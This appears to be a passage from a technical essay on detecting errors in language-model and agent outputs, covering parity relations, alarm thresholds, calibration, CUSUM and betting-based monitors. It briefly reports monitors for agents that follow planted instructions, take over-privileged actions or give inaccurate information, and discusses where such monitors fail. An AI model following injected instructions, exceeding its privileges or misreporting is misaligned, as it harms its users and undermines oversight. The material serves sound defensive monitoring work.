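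In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan (2016) write the measurements as $z = Hx + v + f$, where $v is noise and $f$ is the fault, and multiply them by a matrix $Q$ with $QH = 0$, which leaves $Q(v + f)$. Noise means this is never exactly zero, so the receiver squares the components, adds them, and compares the sum with a threshold. Their simplest example has three measurements of one quantity, like three thermometers in a room.

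With satellites from a single system, such as GPS, the numbers are as follows:

| Satellites in view | Surplus measurements | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Calculate a position, with no check |
| 5 | 1 | Detect a fault in one satellite |
| 6 | 2 | Detect the fault and exclude that satellite |

With five satellites, a receiver can detect that the measurements are inconsistent, but it can't tell which one is faulty, because leaving out any satellite leaves four measurements, and four always fit some position. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and test whether the other five agree. If some group of five passes, the receiver uses that group, and if none does, the aircraft has to abandon the procedure. Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces the number of interrupted approaches but increases the risk of using a wrong position, because the receiver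 sometimes excludes the wrong satellite.

These counts are minimums. The receiver's ability to detect and identify a fault also depends on where the satellites are relative to the user (National Academies, *The Global Positioning System*, 1995). In some arrangements, a fault in one satellite affects the measurements in almost the same way as a change in the user's position, so it lies close to an undetectable direction.

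A different kind of instrument can take the place of a satellite. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009), a receiver that also uses a barometric altimeter needs one satellite fewer: four to detect a faulty satellite and five to exclude it. The altimeter gets height from air pressure, so a satellite fault doesn't affect it. In the invoice example, the purchase order has the same role as the altimeter.

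Aviation also has requirements for how well the check must work. For some landing approaches, the ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires an advanced form of RAIM to warn the pilot of dangerously misleading information within six seconds. Designers can work towards such requirements because they have a model of the noise and can calculate the worst possible fault. A company that reads invoices with a language model has the advantage of exact relations instead of noisy distances, but nobody can predict how often the model's errors will still satisfy those relations and go undetected.

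### Predicting the next reading

The relations so far connect readings taken at one moment, but others connect readings taken at different times. For example, a car's speed now should equal its speed a second ago plus the change from its acceleration since then. An observer is a program that uses such relations to simulate the machine while it runs. It predicts each reading, and the difference between the prediction and the measurement is the residual. The best-known observer is the Kalman filter, which corrects its prediction after each measurement by an amount that depends on how noisy the machine and the sensors are.

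Observers and parity relations are close relatives. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) sets them side by side. Every observer-based residual has the form

$$r = R(\hat{M}y - \hat{N}u)$$

where $u$ stands for the commands sent to the machine, $\hat{M}$ and $\hat{N}$ come from the model of the machine, and $R$ is a filter chosen by the designer. The parity version collects readings over several time steps and multiplies them by a matrix that cancels the machine's unknown state, exactly as $V$ cancels the unknown net amount.

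An observer for a language model would need a prediction of what the text should be. The probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word are poorly suited to this, because they come from the source under test and measure how typical a word is rather than whether it is correct. For example, a tax amount of 240 is no less typical than one of 200, even if only 200 is correct.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, build a separate predictor for systems in which several agents pass work to one another. They divide a run into stages and turn the visible output of each stage into a short list of numbers, $y_k$. Leaving out the fault term, the model is

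$$x_k = F_k x_{k-1} + B_k u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C_k x_k + v_k$$

Here $x_k$ is a hidden state, $u_k$ is the information given to the stage, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are noise. The matrix $F_k$ describes how much of a deviation carries over from the previous stage. Zhang and colleagues fit the model to runs without faults, using a Kalman filter where the state is hidden. In failed runs, they then look for the step whose fault would best explain the residuals.

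On runs from a benchmark of tool use, the method picked the right step 37.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% for guessing and 16.5% for the best of three ways of asking GPT-5.5. On runs of Magentic-One, the figures were 39.3%, 13.6% and 31.5%. These improvements don't show that prediction over time works for text as it does for machines. When Zhang and colleagues set $F$ to zero, so that nothing carried over between stages, accuracy fell to 27.6% on the tool-use runs but only to 35.9% on Magentic-One, which is within the variation between repetitions. The method was also tested only on runs already known to have failed, so these tests don't measure its false alarm rate.

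The deeper difficulty is that a predictor fitted to healthy agent runs predicts what a step usually looks like, whereas an observer for an engine predicts the air flow itself. A wrong total usually looks like a right one, so the predictor is likely to miss it. Dubey's learned monitor, which also predicts each step from the ones before it, had the same problem, and its score did not change in response to the invented number. For text, explicit relations between particular readings are more promising than a general predictor.

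### Relations available for language

Language tasks offer several kinds of relation that correct readings satisfy whatever the true values are. They therefore work in the same way as linear equations, though most of them take other forms.

| Relation | On the invoice | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema (rules for fields and formats) | The total is a number with a currency | A refusal, or text in place of a number | Any well-formed wrong number |
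| Arithmetic | Net + tax = total | One misread amount | Figures from the wrong page |
| Database record | Net matches the order, and the account matches the one on file | Wrong page, another company's account | An error in the record, or a lookup of the wrong record |
| Quotation | The figure 1,200 occurs in the invoice text | An invented figure | An omission, or a real figure in the wrong role |
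| Tool result | A reported sum equals the sum of the amounts a tool returned | Arithmetic slips, invented inputs | A wrong value from the tool |
| Logical complement | "The goods arrived in full" and "Something was missing" | A yes to both | The wrong answer to both |

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these in a single system. Before launch, engineers shake a satellite's folded solar panels and reduce the shaking at frequencies where the panels would respond too strongly. Two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read Chinese records of each test's conditions and filled in a form with 76 fields. An ordinary numerical program then used the form to determine where to reduce the shaking.

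Wu and colleagues placed six checks between the form and the program, none of which uses a model's judgement. Values must have explicit units and be physically plausible. For instance, the response limit must lie between 1 and 20 times the highest input level. Values must also agree with a verbatim quotation from the records, with the other model's form, and with the files from the measuring equipment. The test conditions must match those for which the numerical program's prediction model was trained. The run stops if a value that the program needs fails a check.

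Two models, given five versions of the records and two styles of prompt, produced 20 forms. Without the checks, 16 led to exactly the right decisions, three differed only by rounding, and one ran with seriously wrong values. In that one, Qwen-plus had copied accelerations given in metres per second squared and labelled them as multiples of gravity, which made every level 9.81 times too high. The unit check passed it because each value had a unit, but the other five checks rejected it. This error lies in an undetectable direction for rules that only compare the levels with one another, such as the ratio of the limit to the input, because they can't detect that all the levels have grown by the same factor. Checking against the measurement files could reveal the error because they contain levels that the model did not write.

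Wu and colleagues also inserted 16 errors into fields that the program uses, and the checks stopped all of them. This is limited evidence that the checks would catch real misreadings, because the researchers changed only one model's form and kept the original quotations. Each error therefore conflicted with the other model's correct form, and a changed number no longer matched its quotation. A real misreading might appear in both forms or come with a quotation from the wrong paragraph.

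The quotation check missed the two inserted errors that were omissions. One left out a whole axis of the test, and the other listed one aborted run where there had been two. Everything that remained in the form was a true quotation, so the check passed it. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is essential for catching omissions, but their results also support using the comparison with the measurement files. Both omissions got through when they accepted any value that had either a valid quotation or the other model's agreement, and adding that comparison stopped both. A second model seems essential only where no outside record lists what the form should contain.

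A model can also quote a real number but give it the wrong role. Qwen-plus repeatedly gave 65 g, the limit for reducing the shaking, as the threshold for aborting the test. The sentence it quoted does contain 65 g, so a general check accepted the value, and only a rule that looked for words about aborting removed it. However, of the 61 values that the stricter quotation rules deleted across all the forms, 53 were correct. Most of these were deleted because the model had shortened the quotation or quoted too little. For the invoice, the equivalent rule would require the word "total" near the figure and raise an alarm whenever a supplier wrote "amount payable" instead.

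### Recomputing totals from tool results

Agents often report figures they calculate from tool results, and the program can check these by repeating the calculation. Dubey tested this on agents that looked up amounts and reported a total. One check adds up the amounts the tools returned in that run and compares the sum with the agent's answer. A coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Neither check needs the correct answer, calibration on healthy runs or a threshold.

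| Check | Runs | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | First set | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and coverage | First set | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Learned monitor | First set | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Totals | Later set | 54% | 0 of 64 |
| Totals and coverage | Later set | 93% | 0 of 64 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the first set of runs, so the fairer test is the later set of 120, which Dubey scored without changing anything. The results were only slightly worse. Checking the totals alone caught about as many failures as the learned monitor, but raised no false alarms.

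The totals caught all 36 arithmetic errors in the later set but only four of the eight runs that Dubey classed as hallucinated. Coverage accounts for the rise from 54% to 93%. In those additional failures, the agent's total followed from the results it had received, but some results were missing, as with the omitted axis in the vibration tests. Recalculation can only test the results that are present, so somebody has to list what should be there. The company can write that list in advance for "add up this supplier's invoices for March" but probably not for "find out why costs rose in March".

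The same checks, unchanged, caught all 110 failures of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. This shows good detection, but the model succeeded on only ten tasks, too few to measure the false alarm rate reliably.

Dubey also tested a rule for individual figures: every amount of money that an agent states must be a tool result or follow from tool results by arithmetic. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures, this rule alone caught six of 11 cases in which the agent had made up an input, with no false alarms on nine healthy runs. Another check tested whether a tool's result had a form that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the content reaching the agent.

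These methods cannot detect the rest of the corrupted content. If a tool returns 1,300 for an amount that is really 1,200, the result has the right form, and the recalculated total matches the agent's total because both contain the same error. Dubey concludes that detecting a wrong but well-formed value requires an external reference. For the invoice, this could be the purchase order.

### Claims that cannot both be true

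Many readings are yes-or-no answers and contain no arithmetic. A program can still obtain a relation by asking the model about a claim and its complement, chosen so that exactly one is true. If the model accepts both, one of its answers must be wrong, but this check doesn't show which.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use complementary pairs of claims, one of which must be false, to study cases where two models accept the same false claim. Ordinary comparison misses these errors because the models agree. They call the share of false claims that both models accept the false agreement rate. Measuring it directly requires someone to label the claims as true or false, but complementary pairs give a lower bound without labels. If both models accept both claims of a pair, then both have accepted the false one, whichever it is.

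The example has 100 pairs of claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the false agreement rate is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they also accept the true claim. The program can certify a rate of at least 6% by counting the pairs in which both models accept both claims. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, and the program can't distinguish these pairs from ones that both models answered correctly.

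The parity method explains why. Let $a$ be 1 if a model accepts the first claim and 0 if it rejects it, and let $b$ be the same for the complement. Exactly one claim is true, so the residual is

$$r = a + b - 1$$

Accepting both claims gives 1 and rejecting both gives −1. If the first claim is true, the correct answers are $(1, 0)$ and the fully reversed ones are $(0, 1)$, and both pairs give zero. The reversal adds $(-1, 1)$ to the correct answers. This is an error of the form $Hc$, because the two possible pairs of correct answers differ by the same amount. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher lower bound is possible without labels or some assumption about which claims are true.

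The share of false agreement that the bound certifies depends on the model. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on sets of simple facts, reading questions and film reviews. For the models' ordinary answers, the bound certified between 71% and 98% of the false agreement. Much of this came from the models answering yes too often, which produces a yes to both claims. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the share was between 30% and 78%. They also trained classifiers to judge both claims of each pair from a model's internal activity. These classifiers made fewer shared errors overall, but the bound certified as little as 5% of their false agreement on one dataset.

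Training or prompting a model to satisfy a relation makes that relation less useful for checking its outputs. A model that has learned to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its remaining errors are complete reversals, in which the related answers agree but are all wrong. Telling a model to make an invoice's figures add up carries the same risk, because incorrect figures can also add up. A company that sees fewer contradictions after an update can't conclude that the model makes fewer errors.

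The pairs must also be complements, meaning that exactly one statement in each pair is true. "The contract allows early termination" and "The contract forbids early termination" may not meet this requirement, because a contract might forbid it in the first year and allow it afterwards. A model that accepts both could then be right but would be wrongly counted as making an error. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs mechanically from existing datasets. A company that had another language model write the pairs would need to check them first.

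### Which tasks offer relations

A task offers useful relations when the same fact is recorded in more than one place and the model controls only some of those records. Bookkeeping is close to ideal because people keep its records partly to compare them. Reading forms, copying test conditions and reporting sums from a database are also good candidates because, like bookkeeping, they provide more readings than unknowns.

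Wu and colleagues had a model write a short summary of the final results, and a program compared every number in it with the table cell that the sentence referred to. They introduced 30 errors into each summary by swapping numbers between cells, and the program caught all of them. Checking only that each number occurred somewhere in the table missed these errors. Similar checks are possible for names, dates and amounts in longer texts. It is harder to check whether a summary leaves out the most important point, because that requires a list of important points that the model did not write.

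An open judgement gives very few relations to check. If a company asks a model whether a supplier is reliable, it has one reading and one unknown, so it has no surplus reading to check the answer against. Asking about the supplier's prices or staff doesn't help, because each new reading comes with a new unknown. The company can also ask whether the supplier is unreliable, which should get the opposite answer, but a model with a mistaken view of the supplier will probably answer both questions consistently. The company can check facts in the model's reasoning, such as the number of late deliveries, against its own records. But no record shows whether six late deliveries make a supplier unreliable, so for that judgement the company can only ask the model again or ask a different one.

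## Setting the alarm

Some residuals hardly need a threshold. On a correctly read invoice, net + tax − total differs from zero by at most a few cents, because some suppliers round the tax on each line. Other scores have no natural limit. When a company asks a model the same question several times, the answers may differ slightly or a lot, and someone has to decide how much disagreement should stop a payment.

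### False alarms and misses

Statisticians treat this decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output is good, and the check rejects it when a score $r$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The check then has two error rates:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(r > h \mid \text{good}), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(r \le h \mid \text{bad})$$

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. To reduce both, the company needs a score that separates good outputs from bad ones more clearly.

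*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) used four scores to detect wrong answers from four openly available models. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the scores measured how much the answers varied. A question counted as good if at least 18 of the 20 answers were close to a reference answer. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a combination of the four scores caught between 82% and 91% of the bad questions in a trivia dataset, depending on the model, but only 57% to 71% on questions about a given passage. The false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate, which has to be measured on bad outputs. Scores of this kind also miss any wrong answer that a model repeats every time.

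### Base rates and costs

Suppose the company's software makes 10,000 payments a day and 1% of them are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad ones and has a false alarm rate of 2%, which sounds good. On an average day, the result is:

| | Good payments | Bad payments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 198 | 90 | 288 |
| No alarm | 9,702 | 10 | 9,712 |
| All | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

More than two thirds of the alarms are false because there are 99 good payments for every bad one. If a clerk needs five minutes for each alarm, the alarms take 24 hours of work a day. With a better model, an even larger share of the alarms is false. If only 0.1% of payments are bad, the same check raises nine true alarms and about 200 false ones, and a clerk who sees 22 false alarms for each true one may stop looking carefully. If 1% of payments are bad, as before, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%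 for half the alarms to be true.

The best threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad payments, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Stopping a payment with score $r$ is worthwhile if

$$\frac{P(r \mid \text{bad})}{P(r \mid \text{good})} > \frac{C_F}{C_M} \cdot \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

The left side measures how strongly the score points to a bad payment. If a false alarm costs 5 in clerk time and a miss costs 500, the right side is 0.99, so the company should stop a payment even when its score is about as likely for a good payment as for a bad one. If a miss costs only 20, the right side is about 25, and the company should act only on strong evidence. Large payments cost more to miss, so a lower threshold makes sense for them.

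A company rarely has enough examples of bad payments to estimate the left side well. Instead, it usually chooses a false alarm rate that its clerks can handle, sets the threshold to produce that rate, and measures how many bad payments the check catches.

### Rates per step and per task

A false alarm rate can refer to one step or to a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this point about activation monitors, which read a model's internal activity to predict what it will do. If each of $n$ steps has a false alarm rate of $p$ and the steps are independent, the rate for the task is

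$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a false alarm rate $p$ of 5% per step, a good task of 10 steps sets off at least one alarm 40% of the time, and one of 20 steps 64% of the time. If four fields of an invoice are checked separately, each with a false alarm rate of 2%, a correct invoice sets off at least one alarm 7.8% of the time.

Steps are seldom independent. An unusual invoice layout may trigger alarms in all four fields together, so the false alarm rate per invoice stays closer to 2%. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, an engineer can say only that the false alarm rate per task lies between $p$ and $np$. The simple solution is to record the highest score in each good task and choose the threshold from those maximums, which sets the rate per task directly.

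### Calibrating on good examples

To choose a threshold, the company can run its check on invoices that a clerk has confirmed the model read correctly. Suppose it uses the highest score among $m$ such invoices. This threshold is too low if all $m$ scores happen to lie below the level that 5% of correct invoices exceed, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. To be confident at level $1 - \delta$ that the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, the company therefore needs

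$$(1 - \alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a rate of 5% requires 59 independent examples. The formula gives 149 for the 2% rate in the payment example and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Ten readings of one invoice count as one example because they are not independent.

A check that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. Dubey's recalculated totals raised none on 64 healthy runs, but a check with a true false alarm rate of 4.6% would have a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, 9,900 good payments a day would produce about 455 false alarms. An exact relation gives other reasons to expect a low rate, but 64 runs are too few to establish one.

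A company that runs several checks on one invoice has the same problem as one that checks several steps. Li and colleagues deal with it by converting each score into a conformal p-value, which compares the score with those of correct examples:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of correct examples that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of correct examples}}$$

If two of 99 correct invoices score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. Li and colleagues correct for multiple testing by sorting the p-values and giving each a stricter limit than it would have alone. With four scores and an intended false alarm rate of 10%, the limits are 0.012 for the smallest p-value, then 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, leaving aside a small safety factor. The check raises an alarm if any p-value is within its limit, so one very unusual score or four moderately unusual ones can trigger it. But in their experiments,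 they used data to adjust the limits until the false alarm rate was 10%, so the detection rates above don't test the theoretical limits.

Conformal risk control extends this approach from false alarms to other losses, such as the share of all payments that are bad and still go through. Let each of $n$ labelled examples have a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be their total loss at a given threshold. The company picks the loosest threshold for which

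$$\frac{L + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 2,499 labelled invoices and a limit of 0.2%, the threshold may let at most four bad ones through, because (4 + 1)/(2,499 + 1) is 0.2%. The expected loss on a new invoice is then at most 0.2%. Gao cites earlier work that applied this method to verifiers, which are models that score another model's answer step by step. That work flagged a whole answer if any step crossed the threshold, so the guarantee covered whole answers instead of individual steps.

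All of these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration examples. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists reasons why they often won't: users adapt to earlier answers, document collections change, tools feed results back to the model, and suppliers update their models. Xie recommends tracking the calibrated score and, if it shifts, suspending the old guarantee until someone recalibrates the check.

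### Good ranking and poor alarms

Researchers usually summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one (guessing gives 0.5). AUROC measures ranking over the whole range of scores, but a detector's performance at a low false alarm rate depends only on the highest scores. Suppose 95 of 100 good invoices score below every bad invoice, while the other five have odd layouts and score above every bad one. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch one bad invoice also flags those five, so at a false alarm rate of 4% the detector catches no bad invoices.

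Gao found something close to this in practice. For each of four tasks, Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration data and then applied them once to test data.

| What the monitor predicted | AUROC | Caught, threshold for 5% | Caught, threshold for 10% | Actual false alarms, threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
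| An agent will follow planted instructions (activity averaged over the request) | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| The same (activity at the last word only) | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| An agent will fail a web task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors in the top two rows, which combine internal activity with features of the text, were useful. On high-stakes requests, the combination caught 64% at the 5% setting, compared with 38% for the text features alone. On planted instructions, the version with the higher AUROC raised the less useful alarms, and the other raised false alarms at nearly twice the intended rate. There would have been about a 0.2% chance of that many false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The web task had only 23 independent good examples, too few to support a threshold for either rate.

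The planted-instruction test used one 7-billion-parameter model and had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. It also treated ten attempts at a task as one unit, which is stricter than most deployments. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, so part of the gap between ranking and detection in that row comes from the change of unit.

### Adding up evidence over time

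A threshold on each score wastes information when a fault persists. If a score is slightly too high ten times in a row, no single value may be alarming, but the sequence is. The CUSUM rule (for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current score minus its healthy average, divided by its healthy standard deviation. The constant $k$ pulls the sum down while scores are healthy, and the maximum stops the sum from falling so low during a long healthy period that it delays a later alarm. The rule raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

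*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example in which the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations. With $k = 0.5$, the values after the shift are:

| Value after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| $S$ | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

None of these values would exceed a single-step limit of 3. The sum passes 4 at the third value and 5 at the fifth.

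The best $k$ is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, derives this from the likelihood ratio. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between "shifted by $\delta$" and "not shifted" is $\delta(z - \delta/2)$, so adding up $z - \delta/2$ accumulates evidence for the shift. The rule with $k = \delta/2$ detects a shift of size $\delta$ faster than any other rule with the same average time between false alarms.

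For a shift of one standard deviation, Bourazas's formula and the tables in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* give these averages for rules that watch for changes in both directions:

| Rule | Steps to detect the shift | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step limit of 3 | 44 | 370 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, threshold 4 | 8 | 169 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, threshold 5 | 10 | 465 |

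With a threshold of 4, CUSUM is more than five times as fast as the single-step limit but raises false alarms about twice as often. If it checks only for increases, the interval between false alarms doubles to 338 steps. With a threshold of 5, CUSUM is still faster than the single-step limit and also raises fewer false alarms. It loses its speed advantage for large shifts. At three standard deviations, the single-step limit takes 2.0 steps on average and CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes 2.6, so engineers often run both.

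These figures assume independent scores. In an example from Bourazas, the nominal interval between false alarms is 200 steps, but it falls to 38 if each score keeps half of the previous score's deviation from the average. This matters for agents because consecutive steps of a task tend to resemble each other. The standard remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are closer to independent.

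### A monitor for agent runs

Dubey's monitor for agents is an alarm of this kind. After each step, software records 43 numbers in three channels. The first channel encodes the step's three-character sequences of text as 32 numbers. Four numbers in the second channel describe how improbable the model's chosen words were. The third channel records the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error. Later versions add up to 17 more numbers, including the similarity between the step and the original task.

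A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and never change, so fitting it to healthy runs takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. The residual is the squared difference between prediction and measurement, scaled by the usual error on healthy runs. For each of the three channels, the monitor takes the largest residual, standardizes it and feeds it into a separate CUSUM. It raises an alarm when any of the three sums crosses the threshold.

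Separate sums matter because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would almost vanish in an average over all 43. In simulations, the conventional network outperformed Dubey's once it used the same separate sums, so the summing seems to matter more than the choice of predictor. Dubey chose the threshold from the highest sum that each healthy run reached, typically so that 5% of healthy runs would exceed it at some point. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds and needs no second language model.

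The data comprised 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, 770 of them with live agents and real tools. The agents used Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind current models. Most of the failures were ones that Dubey had deliberately caused. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the monitor caught these shares:

| Failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
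| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool output | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

To improve the low detection rate for wrong content, Dubey added nine measurements of content, such as whether a tool's result is relevant to the query. Across ten datasets, these raised the detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and slightly improved the detection of behavioural failures. They had no effect where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged, and they still missed wrong but plausible numbers. No version detected slow changes of goal.

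Accumulation helped more when more steps remained after the fault began. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler, memoryless check that measures how far each step is from the average healthy step. Over 1,002 runs with deliberate failures, the monitor's detection rate was higher by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, by 14 points for four to eight steps, and by 40 points for nine or more. The same effect appears in Gemini's runs. The monitor caught 38% of their failures, compared with 57% for Qwen on the same tasks, but Gemini's runs typically had four steps left after the fault and Qwen's had eight. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen. This fits the CUSUM arithmetic, in which a moderate shift takes about eight steps to detect.

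### Moving the monitor to another model

The monitor's weakest point is calibration. When Dubey moved it from Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, because it was calibrated to Qwen's normal behaviour and flagged Llama's as a fault. Recalibration raised the AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885, which shows that Llama's failures were detectable. Moving the monitor from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to the 3-billion-parameter one also reduced its performance to chance, but this result is harder to interpret because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556.

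Refitting takes seconds, but someone has to collect new runs and confirm that they are healthy. According to Dubey, these runs must match the deployed system's model, tools, temperature (which controls how random the model's wording is) and response times. A company that gets a new model version every few weeks would have to do this each time. An unannounced update could cause many false alarms, though these would at least show that something had changed.

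Dubey also tested the monitor on two outside benchmarks. One of them, AFTraj-2K, had 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The AUROC was 0.745, a fair ranking, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of runs would do as well. Most of the failed runs ended too soon for the monitor to accumulate evidence, with 61% ending within three steps of the fault and only 7% having nine or more steps left. Among that 7%, the monitor detected 51% of failures, compared with 17% for the check without memory.

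On the other benchmark, ATBench, the AUROC was similar at 0.779, but the monitor detected only 31% of unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the cases in which an agent took an action with more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. The 4% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to catch wrong invoice totals.

Even on data like its own, the monitor would raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. In the comparison with recalculated totals, it caught 54% of failures and raised alarms on 17% of healthy runs. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 daily payments were bad, it would raise 54 true alarms and about 1,700 false ones each day.

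### When the reference period is already bad

CUSUM needs a period in which the system works properly, and some faults leave no such period. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 100-turn conversations. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the correct answer to each question. Given the whole conversation, each model answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. When given a correct summary of the state and the latest message instead, the models answered between 65% and 71% correctly over turns 21–100.

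Şenol planned to calibrate the detectors on conversations in which the questions never became harder. But accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, from the first turn, so the data meant to define normal behaviour already contained the fault. For detectors based on accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors based on other measures caught at most 11% of the planned increases in difficulty within 33 turns.

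The rules also did badly in a validation test on the conversations with correct summaries, which didn't have this early collapse. Şenol developed them on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. At least part of this failure came from a delay in the rule, which averaged 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes, but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 Llama conversations where nothing had changed. Because it used turns 1–30 as its reference, it would not help with the early collapse.

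A deployed system couldn't measure its own accuracy, and the measures it could compute were reassuring. For GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and a score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Şenol's explanation is that a model with a wrong picture of the state can still reason from it consistently. In that case, a consistency check would not detect the error.

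Short conversations also limit what any alarm can do. Suppose a detector averages correct and incorrect answers over $W$ turns in each of $m$ conversations. Şenol shows that, with false alarm rate $\alpha$ and detection rate $\beta$, it can detect a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ only if

$$p_0 - p_1 \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1 - p_i)}$ and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. Starting from 80% accuracy, with 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points in one conversation, 10 points across six and 5 across eighteen. These figures are for a single look at the average. In simulations of detectors that looked repeatedly, one conversation was enough only for falls of about 50 points.

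The models in this study are old, and a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate for the difficulty levels Şenol had prepared. Current models probably don't collapse by turn 20 on such questions. But the formula applies to any model, and according to it, pooling many conversations or invoices is better than watching each one separately.

### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM also requires the engineer to decide in advance what to measure and to know how that measurement is distributed when the system is healthy. Both are difficult for text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that selects what to measure while it runs.

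The detector works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. Before each new item $X_t$ arrives, the gambler uses the earlier items to choose a function $f_t$ that should be higher after the change. The return on the bet is the function's value on the new item minus its average over a calibration set $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ from before the change:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

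$M$ is the gambler's total wealth, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The 1 added to the wealth at each step starts a new game, because the change could begin at any time.

For example, suppose 20% of a company's invoices are handwritten and the gambler bets that this share has risen. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a handwritten invoice multiplies wealth by 1.4 and a typed one by 0.9. While the share stays at 20%, the average factor is $0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the bets make no profit on average. If the share rises to 60%, the average factor is 1.2 and wealth grows quickly. Because no function can make an expected profit before a change, the gambler can switch functions at any time without causing extra false alarms. If the alarm goes off when $M$ reaches 200, false alarms are at least 200 items apart on average.

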